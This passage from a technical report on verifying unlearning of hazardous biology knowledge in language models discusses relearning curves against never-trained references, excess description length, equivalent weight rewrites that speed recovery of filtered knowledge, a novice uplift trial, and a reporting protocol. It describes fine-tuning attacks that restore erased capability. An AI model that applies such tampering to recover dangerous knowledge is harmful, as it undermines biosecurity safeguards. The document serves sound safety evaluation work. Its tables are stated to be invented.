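### Relearning against a reference

Any capable model can learn the material from scratch, so recovery after fine-tuning means little without a comparison. The best reference is a model that never saw the data. Let *A*_U(*n*) be the unlearned model's accuracy after fine-tuning on *n* examples and *A*_N(*n*) the accuracy of the never-trained model after the same fine-tuning. The excess recovery is

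*E*(*n*) = *A*_U(*n*) − *A*_N(*n*)

The percentages in this table are invented.

| Fine-tuning examples | 0 | 10 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 26 | 45 | 55 | 60 | 63 |
| Never-trained model | 25 | 27 | 34 | 50 | 62 |
| Excess recovery | 1 | 18 | 21 | 10 | 1 |

The two models perform similarly before fine-tuning and again after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Only the results in between show that the unlearned model had kept much of the knowledge.

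Peleg and colleagues consider a reference model that was never trained on the target knowledge too expensive to use. That is a fair objection for the largest models, but Kaleem built such references for small models, and O'Brien's team did so for models with 6.9 billion parameters. A developer could make the comparison on a smaller model trained in the same way, though the larger one may behave differently.

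Small differences between these curves can be noise. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on 1,020 of the WMDP biology questions and tested them on the other 255. On a test of that size, the difference between two accuracies near 50% has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so a 10-point difference would be only just convincing. Some of the unlearning methods slowed recovery when the learning rate was small, but none prevented it once the researchers had tried enough learning rates. Each curve should therefore use the best learning rate found for that model.

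Recovery also depends on the fine-tuning data. *BLUR* (2025) graded harmless texts by their relevance to the removed knowledge and found that more relevant texts restored more of it, although even loosely related ones had some effect. For a conjunction, the most informative texts cover the ingredients but never the combination. If the combination returns faster in the unlearned model than in the reference, the unlearned model's weights had kept some link between the ingredients. If both models work out the combination equally fast, the excess *E*(*n*) is zero even though both now have the dangerous capability, so a report needs to include *A*_U(*n*) as well.

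Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a related measure in bits. They record the loss ℓᵢ on each training example just before the model learns from it, and subtract the final model's average loss on new examples:

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − *L*_final)

The total estimates how much generalizable information the model learned from the data. As another invented example, suppose a model's loss is 2 bits per question until it masters the subject and 0.5 bits afterwards. An unlearned model that needs 20 examples to master it learns about 30 bits, while a reference model that needs 1,000 learns about 1,500. A small total alongside a large improvement in performance suggests that fine-tuning brought out knowledge the model already had.

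The total depends on the training method, so both models must be trained with the same one. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule affecting only a small share of examples adds little to the total, so a developer should calculate it only on examples of the dangerous combination. In their paper, they support the measure with proofs and toy models.

Relearning speed is also an imperfect guide to what the weights contain. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a one-weight model that outputs *aX*, where *a* is the weight, *X* is +1 or −1, and the correct label is *X* itself. When *a* = 0, the output contains no information about the label. But the loss is ½(*a* − 1)², whose gradient at zero is −1, so one training step of size 1 sets *a* to 1 and makes every output correct.

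Slow relearning can be just as misleading. Small BERT models scrubbed of a task took 252 steps on average to relearn it, while models that had never learned the task took 75. By the formula above, the scrubbed models' excess recovery would be negative for much of the curve. Yet when the researchers rewrote one scrubbed model's weights in an equivalent form that gave exactly the same outputs, it relearned the task in 25 steps instead of 280.

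Rosati and colleagues then rewrote the weights of a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* into an equivalent form that learns faster. After brief fine-tuning on hazardous biology questions, it scored 69.3% on the training questions, while the unfiltered model scored 68.9%. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering. This goes further than the evidence, because they compared a sped-up filtered model with an unfiltered one in its original form. On held-out questions the filtered model still trailed, at 54.0% against 60.0%, though three runs each are too few to be sure of that gap. A fair test should try several equivalent forms of each model and compare the fastest.

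### Whether people can do more

A benchmark measures what a model can answer, but the danger depends on what people can do with the answers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 novices, who spent eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025 working on five tasks that modelled the process of producing a virus from a genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers.

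Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 monitored steps. An analysis added afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

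These models did well on biology benchmarks, so the trial is a reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of danger. In one task they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, which a novice may not be able to spot. Likewise, a lower WMDP score after erasure is not evidence that people can do less with the model's help.

The trial doesn't show that AI help is harmless either, because it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, and an expert could correct errors that stopped a novice.

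Testing an eraser this way would take far more people. Suppose the unedited model raised completion of the core tasks from 6.6% to 9.2%, and the edit removed the whole gain. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so developers will have to rely mainly on tests of the model itself.

### A minimal protocol

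A developer who claims to have removed a dangerous combination while keeping its ingredients should report at least:

1. The combination, the ingredients to keep and the attacker's assumed access, all chosen before the edit.
2. Usable information in bits, with an error range, from new probes of several sizes at every layer after the edit, both with and without each ingredient supplied.
3. Scores on the ingredients, on harmless combinations and on dangerous combinations left out of the edit, in multiple-choice and open form.
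4. Relearning curves for the edited model and a never-trained one, using texts about the ingredients as well as hazardous texts, with the fastest settings found for each model.
5. The results of an outside team that chose its own attacks, and the time, data and computing power it had.

No finite set of attacks can prove that knowledge is absent, because the next attack might succeed. If *k* attacks drawn at random all fail, one can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3/*k* of all such attacks would work. Twenty failures are compatible with a success rate of 14%, and real attackers don't choose at random. Measuring information at release can't prove that knowledge is absent either, as the one-weight model shows.

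The objection correctly rules out a claim of absolute removal, but a developer can still claim that no attack within a stated budget made the edited model more capable than a model that never saw the material. Other people can check this claim, and a single successful attack would refute it. A model that never saw the material is also the relevant baseline for deciding whether to release the weights, because removing knowledge can't be expected to work better than never teaching it.

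A proof like LEACE's can cover attacks that nobody has tried. Until an eraser for language models has a comparable guarantee against nonlinear readout, developers can only test whether conjunctive knowledge has been erased, and they will need to repeat those tests as attacks improve.
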